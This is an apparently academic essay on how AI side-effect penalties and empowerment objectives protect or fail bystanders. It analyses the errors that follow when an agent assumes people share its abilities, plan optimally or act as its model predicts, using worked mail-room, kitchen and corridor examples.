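The agent's own ability is the right thing to measure for Turner and colleagues' purpose. They picture designers who give a robot a faulty objective, notice the mistake and correct it. Damage matters if it stops the same robot from carrying out the corrected objective. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) hopes that an agent which stays able to pursue random goals will also stay able to pursue the correct one. Krakovna and colleagues similarly justify their future-task method by saying that side effects matter because "we may want the agent to perform other tasks" in the same environment. The error arises when a designer uses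 one of these measures to protect somebody else.

A penalty that assumes bystanders have the agent's own abilities sometimes protects them anyway. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, the direct path to the goal runs into a pacing human, and contact removes the human from the grid. An ordinary agent walked straight through. The agent with the penalty went round, although its reward functions assigned random numbers to states and weren't written with the human in mind. Presumably it went round because removing the human puts every state that contains the human out of the agent's reach, which is also how the penalty would protect a vase.

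A penalty based on the agent's own ability to reach states fails to protect people when the agent can get round the damage and they can't, and it restrains the agent less as the agent becomes more capable. With $\gamma_r=1$, an agent that can undo every change it makes has $R=1$ for every state, so its penalty is always zero. With $\gamma_r=0.99$, a change that the agent could undo in five steps lowers the reachability of the old state by about 0.05. For a person who can't undo the change, reachability falls by 1. A coding agent that can restore a deleted file from a backup with one command therefore receives almost no penalty for deleting it, even though a user who doesn't know about the backup has lost the file.

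### Replacing the agent's value function with the bystander's

In the future-task method's simplest version, the agent receives an extra reward when it finishes in state $s'$:

$$\beta\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s')$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, $\beta$ is the importance of future tasks, and $V_i^*$ is the value function of the acting agent itself when it does task $i$ as well as possible. Alamdari and colleagues show that, without discounting, this equals the expected-return term of their considerate objective once the designer sets

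$$\alpha_2=\beta,\qquad P(V)=\sum_{i:\,V_i^*=V}F(i)$$

The future-task method already models every bystander as a copy of the acting agent with an unknown task. The designer can correct the assumed abilities by replacing each $V_i^*$ with a value function calculated from the bystander's own actions, without changing $F$. Improving $F$ alone would not correct them. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in the relative-reachability paper that people's feedback could teach the agent to weight some states more than others, but such weights would only change how much each option counts. Whether an option is open would still depend on what the agent can reach.

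*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that plan with symbolic rules and gives each agent its own set of actions. A goal is achievable for an agent only if some plan made of that agent's own actions reaches it. In the paper's example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't cross oil. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three cells, and if it cleans the right ones it blocks only one goal.

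If the penalty assumes the animals have the truck's abilities, the direct route blocks none of the three, because the truck can drive over oil. Relative reachability would still penalize the route somewhat, because the truck can't restore all the clean ground, but that penalty would be unrelated to where the animals need to walk.

### The kitchen experiments

Alamdari and colleagues tested the difference in a small gridworld kitchen, where the acting agent prepares a meal and then another cook does. Each action subtracts 1 point, and both caring coefficients are 1. They compared three versions of the acting agent. The first has no extra reward. The second has the considerate objective and uses the next cook's true value function. The third is modelled on the future-task method, so it considers the next cook's task but calculates how well the acting agent itself could do it. Unlike the published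 method, it leaves out the inaction baseline and does not consider all possible goals, so the second and third versions differ only in whose abilities they use.

Each cell below lists the extra steps for the acting agent, then the extra steps for the next cook, compared with doing the same task from the starting state without considering anyone. The sign ∞ means the next cook can't finish.

| Acting agent's method | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
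| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra reward | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
| Own abilities | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Next cook's abilities | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the inconsiderate agent leaves the fridge open and ruins the remaining ingredients. The cooks have the same abilities, so both considerate agents take one step to close the door. In Cookies, both considerate agents use one extra step to turn on the oven, which saves the next cook two steps.

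In Peanut, cooking contaminates the kitchen. Cleaning takes one step and is enough for most cooks, but the next cook has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps. The own-ability agent takes one step to clean for the next cook, who still can't use the kitchen, just as if the agent had left without cleaning. Raising the caring coefficient wouldn't help, because a clean kitchen is as good as a disinfected one for someone with the agent's abilities. The agent therefore rates disinfecting one step worse than cleaning at every coefficient.

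Salt is a milder case. The next cook can't finish unless the acting agent puts the salt back on the shelves. The acting agent is tall and the next cook is short. If the acting agent assumes the next cook has its own abilities, it has no reason to prefer either shelf, since using either takes it one step. It may choose the top shelf, and the next cook then needs an extra step. A rule that breaks ties in favour of the lower shelf would have been enough to prevent this, but somebody would have had to think of height first.

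Ability in this sense includes where a person starts from. In another of Alamdari and colleagues' experiments, six agents want to play with the same doll. They all walk equally well, but each enters and leaves at its own place. With a caring coefficient of 10, the own-ability agent left the doll at its own entrance, where it could easily reach the doll if it came back. When it used the others' true value functions, it left the doll close to most of them.

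These results show that the error can do harm, but they give little evidence of how often it does. The researchers built each kitchen scenario by hand to make one point, and they gave the considerate agent the correct value function. No agent had to find out that the next cook had an allergy, which is where a real kitchen robot would be most likely to fail. Alamdari and colleagues mentioned students with severe allergies when they restated the approach in 2024, but reported no new experiment.

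### Later methods

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* later brings back the own-ability assumption on purpose. Its agent learns value functions for random rewards from its own experience, then imagines itself in another's position and values that position with the same functions. The stated reasons are that the two share an environment and can expect similar results from acting in it, and that inferring other people's rewards from their behaviour takes too much computing time.

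The test comes from the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent freed the trapped human in at least 99.5% of episodes in each of the four layouts that had one. An agent trained on the task reward alone did so in fewer than 4% of episodes in three of the four. But the vats also trap the agent for the rest of the episode if it steps into one, which the paper calls a very important feature because it gives the agent the same experience as the trapped human. A robot that could climb out would have learned that stepping into a vat delays it by a step or two, and would have had little reason to free anyone. So the test can't reveal the error that Peanut reveals, and Peanut and Salt remain the most direct evidence on that error.

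*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation. It replaces the value functions with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's strength during operation, with a formal guarantee on the rate of violations. A designer could choose a score that reflects a bystander's abilities. If the score reflects only the agent's abilities, the guarantee will still hold even if a bystander loses options.

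### A robot that thinks everyone has its access

The robot in the mail room can enter every room. If it assumes that A, B, C, D and E can too, then at a caring coefficient of 25 all three places look equally good for the next user, and they differ only in the steps the robot itself must take.

| Key left in | Score in the robot's model | True score | Who can't reach the key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
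| Room 1 | 25 | 10 | A, B, E |
| Room 2 | 24 | 19 | E |
| Common Area | 21 | 21 | Nobody |

The robot leaves the key in Room 1 and locks out three of the five users. The loss is 11 points, compared with 2 when the robot's model left out E. The caring coefficient doesn't affect the choice of room. At 250 the robot still picks Room 1, and the loss grows to 146. It would also pick Room 1 at 0, so an observer couldn't tell it from a robot that doesn't care about the users.

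### Overestimated and underestimated ability

Assuming that people are like the agent can also make the agent underestimate them, since people can do things that robots can't. Whether a mistake leads to over-protection or under-protection depends on where it occurs. Let $V$ be a person's true value function and $\hat V$ the agent's version of it, and write $e(x)=\hat V(x)-V(x)$ for the overestimate in state $x$. The penalty counts the loss from the baseline $b$ to the state $s$ that the agent leaves behind, and the error in that loss is

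$$\big[\hat V(b)-\hat V(s)\big]-\big[V(b)-V(s)\big]=e(b)-e(s)$$

If the agent overestimates the person by the same amount in both states, the mistake cancels out. The penalty is too small when the overestimate is larger in $s$, and too large when it is larger in $b$. Each of these examples follows from a robot judging people by itself:

| The robot's mistake | Example | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
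| Overestimates what people can do afterwards | It leaves the key in a room that E can't enter | Under-protection |
| Overestimates what people could do before | It makes a detour to avoid blocking a cupboard that is too high for anyone else | Over-protection |
| Underestimates what people can do afterwards | It props open a heavy door that it can't push but everyone else can | Over-protection |
| Underestimates what people could do before | It has wheels, and parks a trolley across a staircase | Under-protection |

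Peanut and Salt are both cases of overestimating what the next cook can do afterwards. None of the kitchen scenarios involves an underestimate.

A penalty can also overestimate a bystander's abilities by counting the robot's help among them. Suppose the robot keeps the only key and opens the mail room whenever E asks. E now depends on the robot, but a measure of which states are accessible shows no loss because every state still is. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) makes this objection to relative reachability and attainable utility preservation. It instead uses empowerment, calculated from the bystander's own actions, so it also needs a model of those actions.

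Assuming that people can do very little is safe only up to a point. In the mail room, if E has just received a badge for Room 2 and the robot doesn't know, the robot walks 3 unnecessary steps to the Common Area, but everyone still gets their mail. If the robot instead assumes that E can't use the key anywhere, E adds nothing to the score of any place, the three scores become 10, 19 and 16, and the robot leaves the key in Room 2. E could have reached the Common Area but gets no package, as would happen if the robot's model left E out.

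## Assuming bystanders plan perfectly

E can walk into the Common Area but may never think to look for a key there. Most calculations of lost options exclude this possibility because they use the optimal value function, $V^*$, which is the total reward someone would collect by taking the best action for their goal in every state. A person who always does that is an optimal planner. The future-task method assumes optimal value functions throughout. Alamdari and colleagues' formula accepts the value function of any policy, but they chose optimal ones for the experiment with the shared doll.

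Assuming that bystanders plan perfectly is convenient. A value function depends on a policy, and the policy of the person who will next want a package is unknown. If that person plans optimally, the goal and the rules of the environment determine the value function $V^*$. Several policies may be optimal, but they all have the same value in every state. Standard planning methods can therefore compute $V^*$ without any data about the person.

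### When the ranking flips

No real person does better than $V^*$. Let $V^\pi$ be the value under the policy the person actually follows, and let $g(s)=V^*(s)-V^\pi(s)$ be the overestimate, which is never negative. Like a mistake about abilities, it cancels out if it is the same in every state, but usually it differs. Suppose the agent can leave the environment in state $x$ or state $y$, and $x$ looks better for an optimal planner. For the real person, $y$ is better whenever

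$$g(x)-g(y)>V^*(x)-V^*(y)$$

An agent that uses $V^*$ never underestimates the person, but its penalty can still be too low or too high. If the robot blocks an obvious corridor and opens an equally short route through the archive that nobody knows about, $V^*$ stays the same and the penalty is zero. If it blocks an unknown route that is shorter than the corridor, $V^*$ falls and the robot is penalized for removing an option that nobody was using.

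$V^*$ also depends only on the best plan, so it ignores the consequences of mistakes. A cabinet that locks for the rest of the day after one wrong turn of the dial is as good as an open drawer to someone who never makes a wrong turn.

In the mail room, suppose that users normally find the key in Room 2, and that anyone who can enter that room will find it. The Common Area is large and users aren't used to finding keys there, so a user finds the key there only with probability $q$. At a caring coefficient of 25, Room 2 scores $25\times 0.8-1=19$ and the Common Area scores $25q-4$, so the Common Area is better only if $q$ is above 0.92. An optimal-planner model sets $q=1$, so the robot goes to the Common Area however unlikely users are to find the key there.

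| True $q$ | Score, Common Area | Score, Room 2 | Loss from assuming $q=1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 19.75 | 19 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 18.5 | 19 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 13.5 | 19 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 19 | 10.5 |

This mistake harms A, B, C and D. At $q=0.5$ they miss their mail on half of their visits, though they would have got it every time with the key in Room 2, and the robot walks 3 extra steps to cause this. E benefits, because a key in Room 2 is no use to E. At $q=0.9$ the mistake arguably gives the fairer result, because everyone gets mail nine times out of ten, while the better-scoring choice would always serve four people and never serve E.

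It matters a lot that the lapses are concentrated in one place. If users found the key with probability $q$ wherever the robot left it, the scores would be $20q-1$ and $25q-4$, and the Common Area would win for any $q$ above 0.6. Evenly spread lapses just act like a smaller caring coefficient. (25 × 0.6 is 15, the weight at which the robot switched between these two rooms in the original example.)

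### Perfect planners know where everything is

An optimal planner in these models also sees the whole state of the environment, including where the robot has just put the key. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) study what goes wrong when a real person doesn't see everything. They define an epistemic side effect as a change to someone's knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective did not specify. The agent may create a false belief by quietly eating the cake that someone plans to have after dinner, or leave a person ignorant by changing their password or moving an object without their knowing where.

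If $V^*$ is computed in a model where the person sees everything, an agent that changes their password gets no penalty, because the model lets them type the new password and so the value of their account doesn't fall. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, a talk on the same work, McIlraith (2023) argues that changes to people's beliefs may be more dangerous than physical ones, because people can see a broken vase and respond to it but can't inspect the beliefs in someone else's head.

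Klassen and colleagues cover some of these cases by replacing $V(s')$ in the considerate objective with $V(h,s')$, where the history $h$ is everything the person has observed and done. The rest of the objective stays the same. A person who sees only part of the environment acts on what they have seen so far, so a value that depends on the state alone isn't well defined for them. The history determines what they will do next, and the state determines what will happen when they do it. If nobody watched the robot, $h$ is empty, and people go on believing that things are where they used to be.

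They tested this in a simulated kitchen. A robot cooks a meal and leaves, and then a person comes in who didn't see the robot work and can't see into closed cupboards. Utensils start in the corner cupboard and dishes in the right-hand one. The person wants one or the other, but the robot doesn't know which, and the person looks first where it used to be. One version of the robot ignored the person, a second used the considerate objective but assumed the person sees everything, and a third used $V(h,s)$. The table gives the points the person lost because of what the robot did, at 1 point per extra step, 10 for a fall and 5 for getting sick.

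| Situation | Robot ignores the person | Robot assumes the person sees everything | Robot models what the person has seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants dishes, will check both cupboards | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants utensils, will check both cupboards | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wants dishes, will check only one cupboard | never finds them | 0 | 0 |
| Wet floor with a warning sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Expired food in a cupboard | 8 | 8 | 0 |

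In the first three situations, the robot that ignores the person puts everything in the corner cupboard, which is quickest. The robot that assumes full knowledge puts everything in the right-hand cupboard, because a person who knew where things were would reach it in fewer steps. This does little harm, partly by luck, because the dishes belonged there anyway. Someone who wanted utensils and checked only one cupboard would never find them, and none of the five experiments covers that case. The third robot gives up 4 points of its own reward to put each item back where it came from.

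The full-knowledge assumption does worse in the last two situations. In the first, the robot's shortest path knocks over the wet-floor sign. The second robot assumes the person would see the wet floor without the sign, so it has no reason to go around, and the person slips. In the other, the robot leaves a cupboard open, and the person sees food they didn't know was there but can't see that it has expired. They eat it and get sick, although the belief the robot gave them was true. The third robot uses a step to close the cupboard.

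In the third situation, the robot's wrong model did no harm. The robot expected the person to check both cupboards, but the person gave up after one. The robot had put the dishes where the person believed they were, which protects people however badly they search. This is a good reason to put things back in their usual place, although in the mail room E can't enter that place.

As in the earlier kitchen experiments, the researchers gave the robot a lot of help by writing the possible human policies by hand and telling it how likely each one was. A better model of belief may also reintroduce the assumption of perfect planning in another form. Classical logics of knowledge and belief assume that people believe every logical consequence of what they believe, which real people don't. Klassen and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently advanced language model might be able to answer questions about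 what someone would believe in a given situation.

A robot can also sometimes give bystanders knowledge easily, but it has no reason to do so if it assumes they plan optimally. Suppose that $q$ is 0.7, and that a note on the mail-room door raises it to 1 and takes the robot 1 step. The Common Area with a note scores $25-5=20$, compared with 19 for Room 2 and 13.5 for the Common Area without a note. A robot that sets $q=1$ from the start would count the note as a wasted step.

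### Counting what people will manage to do

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, put the person's limits inside the measure of what that person can do, and Heitzig and Potham revised the measure in the 2026 paper on a fair objective. A goal $g$ is a set of states that the person might want to bring about. The goal-attainment capability $C_g(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is already in $g$, and 0 if the process has ended somewhere else. Otherwise it is

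$$C_g(s)=\gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big]$$

where $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor and $s'$ is the next state. The average is over what a person with goal $g$ would do according to the robot's model, mistakes included. So $C_g$ is the discounted probability that the person gets there. For fetching a package with the key in the Common Area, leaving out discounting, it equals $q$, where an optimal-planner model would give 1.

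The person's individual power adds up the capabilities over all the goals they might have:

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Power is measured in bits, and someone who can attain any one of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits. The exponent $\zeta$ has to be greater than 1, so a goal that the person attains half the time counts for less than half as much as a certain one. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes at one half each, gives $\log_2(4\times\tfrac14)=0$ bits when $\zeta=2$. Heitzig and Potham prefer $\zeta=2$ partly for its symmetry. If $k$ outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, the person's power is $-\log_2 k$, the negative of the power that full control over $k$ outcomes gives. Negative power therefore means that chance affects the outcome more than the person does.

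The robot can model a person as acting out of habit with probability $\nu$ and as Boltzmann-rational with parameter $\beta$ otherwise. If mail-room users act out of habit in a share $\nu$ of their visits, looking in the old place and giving up, then $q$ is at most $1-\nu$, and the Common Area is worth the walk only if $\nu$ is below 8%.

The 2025 model deliberately makes a wrong assumption, that the person expects the robot to take the worst action it hasn't promised to avoid. Heitzig and Potham say this "is not for realism". It gives the robot a reason to make promises, since each promise makes the modelled person less pessimistic and so better at planning. The robot then calculates the person's actual chances using its own real policy, so the pessimism affects what the person does but not how the robot will respond.

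### How many options to offer

Heitzig and Potham show what the measure does in a very simple case. The robot chooses how many options $k$ to offer. Each option leads for certain to a different goal, and the person picks once. The option they want has value 1 to them and the others have value 0, so a Boltzmann-rational person picks the right one with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}$$

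Every extra option is one more thing to pick by mistake. Putting this into the formula for power gives

$$I(k)=\log_2 k+\zeta\log_2 e^{\beta}-\zeta\log_2\big(e^{\beta}+k-1\big)$$

The first term grows with the menu and the last one shrinks the total. Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives $1/k=\zeta/(e^\beta+k-1)$, and therefore

$$k=\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

An optimal planner has infinite $\beta$, and the best menu for such a person is infinitely large, so a robot that assumes perfect planning adds options for as long as it can find more. With $\zeta=2$, the best menu has about 19 options for a person with $\beta=3$ and 2 for a person with $\beta=1$.

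If the robot assumes $\beta=3$ when the true value is 1, it offers 19 options where 2 would be best, and the person's power falls from 0.10 to −1.61 bits. They then pick what they wanted 13% of the time. The table also covers the reverse mistake. Its last column gives the chance that a person gets what they want if they are equally likely to want any of the 19 things, two of which are on the two-option menu.

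| True $\beta$ | Options offered | Picks the right option, if it is there | Power in bits | Gets what they want, out of 19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 73% | 0.10 | 8% |
| 1 | 19 | 13% | −1.61 | 13% |
| 3 | 2 | 95% | 0.86 | 10% |
| 3 | 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 53% |

In the last column, the long menu does better even for the person with $\beta=1$. So people's limits alone don't justify a short menu. The argument for one also requires $\zeta$ to be well above 1, which is a judgement about how little an unreliable option is worth. As $\zeta$ approaches 1, the best menu grows without limit for any positive $\beta$. Setting $\zeta$ well above 1 seems right when a wrong pick deletes a folder, and too strict when it can be undone with a click on "back". In this model a wrong pick ends the process, so the person can't go back.

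The formula for the probability of picking correctly also matters a lot. It makes the eighteenth wrong option as distracting as the first, which is hard to believe of an alphabetical list. Heitzig and Potham allow $\beta$ to vary with the state, which gives the robot a reason to seek out states where people choose well. A robot that assumes one fixed $\beta$ would never find the solution of sorting and labelling the 19 options, even though raising $\beta$ from 1 to 3 this way would add 4.0 bits, compared with 1.7 for cutting the menu to 2.

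### Underestimating people

If the robot assumes $\beta=1$ and the true value is 3, it offers 2 options instead of 19, and the person has 0.86 bits instead of 2.40. In bits, this error is about as large as the opposite one (1.5 against 1.7), but it affects the person differently. With only two options, they have no chance of reaching the other 17 goals, whereas with too many they could still reach any of the 19 with some luck or care. The measure counts every goal equally, so it can't be used to choose which 17 to drop.

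The robot will have trouble noticing this mistake. An observer who knew what a person wanted could easily tell $\beta=3$ from $\beta=1$, since a person with $\beta=3$ picks correctly from two options 95% of the time, against 73% for $\beta=1$. But Heitzig and Potham designed the robot to form no beliefs about people's actual goals, so it can't tell a mistaken pick from a deliberate one. They suggest estimating $\beta$ from other observations, and cite a study that classifies mental workload from brain recordings, which seems impractical in a mail room. It would be easier to notice when a person keeps asking for something that isn't on the menu.

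Underestimating people also makes the robot withhold things that could do harm. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to compare the power a dangerous tool gives someone now with the power they would lose if they hurt themselves with it, and to hand it over only if it believes they most probably won't. In the 2025 version, the robot must also believe that the person is sufficiently rational. A robot that underestimated a competent electrician would withhold dangerous tools from them. It would also have less reason to make promises about its own behaviour, since a promise helps only people who can plan around it.

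The expired food in Klassen and colleagues' kitchen is a similar case. The robot closes the cupboard because it models a person who eats whatever they see. Someone who checks expiry dates would have thrown the food away, and hiding it takes away that chance. In the mail room, if users always find the key but the robot assumes $q=0.5$, it leaves the key in Room 2. The score drops only from 21 to 19, but E gets nothing.

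Both errors come from the human model, and the pressure on that model is mostly toward optimism. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world and so lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour. The 2025 paper lists the share of habit, the habitual behaviour itself, $\beta$, and people's beliefs about one another as the quantities most at risk. On the menu with 19 options, changing the assumed $\beta$ from 1 to 3 raises the calculated power from −1.61 bits to 2.40, though nothing has changed for the person. No real change to the menu gains as much. Any process that keeps whichever model gives the best score, including a developer who compares versions by their results, will tend to pick one that is too optimistic.

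The 2025 algorithm reduces this risk somewhat. It learns how people behave before it trains the robot to increase their power, so the robot's score can't affect the learned behaviour, but someone still has to choose $\beta$ beforehand.

The one experiment can't show what a wrong model of people would do, because the simulated person in training was built to follow the robot's own model. In a small grid, a person stood behind a locked door, and the robot's objective was to increase that person's power over every open cell. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without guessing which cell the person wanted. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people in large environments, and for independent attempts to break the approach.

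## Empowering others with a wrong model of how their actions work

Heitzig and Potham's measure of a person's power requires a set of goals that the person might have, while empowerment measures only how much a person's actions determine what happens next. A robot can therefore try to keep E's empowerment high without knowing whether E wants a package, a coffee or the copier, but it needs a good model of what E's actions do.

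### Information between actions and outcomes

Let $A$ be a person's next action, or a sequence of actions, and $S'$ the state a fixed number of steps later. That number is the horizon. The entropy $H(S')$ measures, in bits, how uncertain the later state is. A certain outcome has 0 bits and four equally likely outcomes have 2. $H(S'\mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows which action the person took. The difference is the mutual information between action and outcome:

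$$I(A;S')=H(S')-H(S'\mid A)$$

Empowerment is the largest value this difference can have, over all ways of choosing actions in the current state $s$:

$$\mathrm{Emp}(s)=\max_{p(a)}\,I(A;S'\mid s)$$

Engineers call such a maximum a channel capacity, the most information a noisy channel can carry. Here the actions are the input and the later state is the output. The distribution $p(a)$, called the probing distribution, is used only for the calculation and need not match how anyone behaves. If every action has one certain result, empowerment is $\log_2$ of the number of different states the person can bring about.

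Effective empowerment replaces the maximum with what the person really does. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, define it as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,I(A_t;S^+\mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $S^+$ is a state from a random later time, with distant times less likely than near ones.

Empowerment and effective empowerment, the mutual information under E's own behaviour, can differ a lot. Say E steps out of the lift and can go to the canteen or the Common Area, and goes to the Common Area nine times out of ten. E's empowerment is 1 bit, but E's effective empowerment is 0.47 bits. If E always goes to the Common Area, it is 0. A robot that penalises losses of effective empowerment could then close either door without penalty, because E's actions already carried no information.

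### A locked corridor and a wet floor

The robot needs to park a trolley in one of two corridors that E uses, blocking that corridor for the day. The robot's map shows four exits from the north corridor and two from the south. E's badge opens only one of the northern exits, but the robot doesn't know this. E has to leave by one of the exits, so each exit is a possible outcome.

| Corridor left open | Exits on the map | Bits in the robot's model | Exits E can use | True bits |
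| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| South | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The robot parks in the south corridor and leaves E with no choice of exit. If the Common Area is one of the southern exits, E also can't get the mail, even if the key is in the right place. With both corridors open, the map shows six exits (2.58 bits), but E really has three (1.58 bits). Blocking the south corridor removes 0.58 bits of choice in the model but 1.58 in reality. For the north corridor, the two figures are reversed.

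A wet floor causes a different error. The robot can leave open either the south corridor or a lobby that it has just mopped, where E slides at random to one of four cells, whatever E tries to do. In the lobby, $H(S')$ is 2 bits, but knowing E's action doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so $H(S'\mid A)$ is also 2 bits and E's empowerment is 0. A robot that measures only $H(S')$ will leave the lobby open. The next table covers milder cases, in which E sometimes slips and lands on any of the four cells with equal chance, but otherwise reaches the intended cell.

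| Chance of slipping | $H(S')$ in bits | Empowerment in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 2 | 1.50 |
| 25% | 2 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 |

The lobby is better than the south corridor only if E slips less than about a quarter of the time. Using the full formula doesn't protect E from a wrong estimate of the slip rate. If the robot assumes a 10% chance of slipping and the true chance is 50%, it chooses the lobby expecting E to get 1.50 bits, but E gets 0.45.

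A robot that knows little about what a person's actions do makes the opposite error and underestimates that person's empowerment, so the penalty protects strangers least. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, point out that an unpredictable environment and a badly trained model lower empowerment in the same way. They were writing about a robot learning what its own actions do, but the same calculation applies to other people. If E is new to the building and the robot's predictions for each of E's actions are spread evenly over the same four cells, the robot calculates 0 bits for E everywhere. It can then block both corridors without a penalty, because E's calculated empowerment can't fall any further.

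### When the designer supplies the model

Salge and Polani proposed human empowerment as one of three drives that would together serve roughly the same purpose as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. In one of their simulations, a laser blocks a person's path but can't hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximises it shields the person without any rule about lasers. It does this only when the person is close enough to get past the laser within the horizon.

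For this calculation, the robot has to detect the person and know which actions they have, what each action does and what they can sense. What they can sense determines which abilities count. In the simulations, the person senses only their own position, so the robot protects only their movement. In the mail room, the same robot would keep E's way clear but would assign no value to the key, because holding a package doesn't change where E is.

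Salge and Polani also fix the person's whole sequence of actions in advance, as most empowerment calculations do, which leaves out the person's ability to react. Suppose one of two lifts is out of order each day, E can see which one on arrival, and the only outcome that counts is whether E gets upstairs. E can choose to go up or stay down, which is 1 bit of empowerment. If E had to pick a lift before arriving, an attempt to go up would work only half the time, and E's empowerment would be 0.32 bits. Salge and Polani acknowledge this limitation.

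In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) add the person's empowerment, multiplied by a coefficient, to the robot's ordinary reward. Their opening example is a robot that operates four doors. One is too small for the person and another leads to the same place as a third, so opening all four gives the person no more options than opening the right two. A robot that didn't know the person's size would count the small door as an exit.

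Exact empowerment takes too long to compute for a robot that works with people in real time, so Du and colleagues have the robot simulate random actions and use the variance of the final positions as a proxy. They state that the proxy assumes noise is the same everywhere and small compared with the effects of actions. The wet lobby violates both assumptions, and the proxy would reward the sliding. Variance also measures how spread out the final positions are instead of how many there are. Two exits 10 metres apart have a variance of 25, while four exits in a row, 1 metre apart, have a variance of 1.25, although they offer two bits of empowerment instead of one.

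The proxy still helped people in a test with 20 participants, who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. An assistant could override their controls but didn't know where the flags were. Participants landed successfully 33% of the time when the assistant was trained with the variance bonus, and 17% of the time when it wasn't. The bonus taught the assistant to keep the craft slow and stable. When the bonus's coefficient was too high, the assistant overrode the pilot and hovered, presumably because a craft can no longer move around once it lands. The person and the assistant steer the same craft, so the bonus measures how controllable the craft is and gives little evidence of how well the assistant could model a particular person.

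### Empowerment against goal inference

Du and colleagues also compared empowerment with goal inference on a small grid. A simulated person walks greedily towards a goal but is surrounded by heavy blocks that only the robot can move. One robot updates probabilities over a list of candidate goals. Another ignores goals and increases the number of distinct states that the blocks and the person could end up in. A run fails if the person hasn't arrived after 1,000 steps. Each table cell gives the success rate over 100 random goals, then the average number of steps in the successful runs.

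| Robot's method | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two candidate goals, true goal on the list | 100%, 4.4 | 100%, 2.6 |
| Two candidate goals, true goal missing | 92%, 4.5 | 55%, 3.3 |
| Every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.4 | 50%, 2.3 |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.2 | 100%, 4.8 |
| Variance proxy | 99%, 8.8 | 100%, 6.7 |
| Robot knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 | 100%, 1.9 |

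When the true goal was missing from the list, goal inference failed in almost half the runs from the centre. The robot sometimes put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the robot no new information, and both stayed there until time ran out. Listing every cell did no better, even though that list always contained the true goal. Empowerment never failed, but from the centre it took about twice as many steps as goal inference with a correct short list.

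The comparison is a little unfair to goal inference because it tests goal inference with a wrong model of the person's goals but tests empowerment with a correct model of the person's actions. The empowerment robot's model correctly allowed the person to move into any free neighbouring cell. If it had also allowed the person to climb over blocks, the robot would have had no reason to move any.

### Learning the model by watching

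Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, avoid the need for a supplied map. Their helper watches another agent, the leader, counts how often it moves from each state to each other state, and uses these frequencies as its model. It then maximises one of three measures of the leader's choice:

- discrete choice, the number of states the leader can reach in $n$ steps,
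- entropic choice, the entropy $H(S')$ of the leader's state after $n$ steps,
- immediate choice, the entropy of the leader's next action.

Nothing in entropic choice requires the helper to know which action the leader took. Franzmeyer and colleagues show what this omits. If the leader's own behaviour serves as the probing distribution,

$$\text{empowerment}=\text{entropic choice}-H(S'\mid A)$$

The two are equal when every action's result is certain, as in their grid experiments, so those experiments couldn't reveal the wet-floor error. Immediate choice also assumes that no two actions lead to the same state. If E doesn't know which northern exits are locked and tries each door equally often, immediate choice gives E 2 bits, though three of the four attempts leave E in the corridor.

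Watching people also changes the direction of the likely mistake. A robot that relies on a map tends to include exits people can't use, while one that relies on observed frequencies can miss exits they rarely use. If E takes an exit on 5% of trips, there is a 36% chance that the robot won't see E use it in 20 trips. Until it does, its model leaves out the exit, so the robot can block it without penalty. From frequencies alone, the robot can't tell a locked door from one that E is saving for an emergency.

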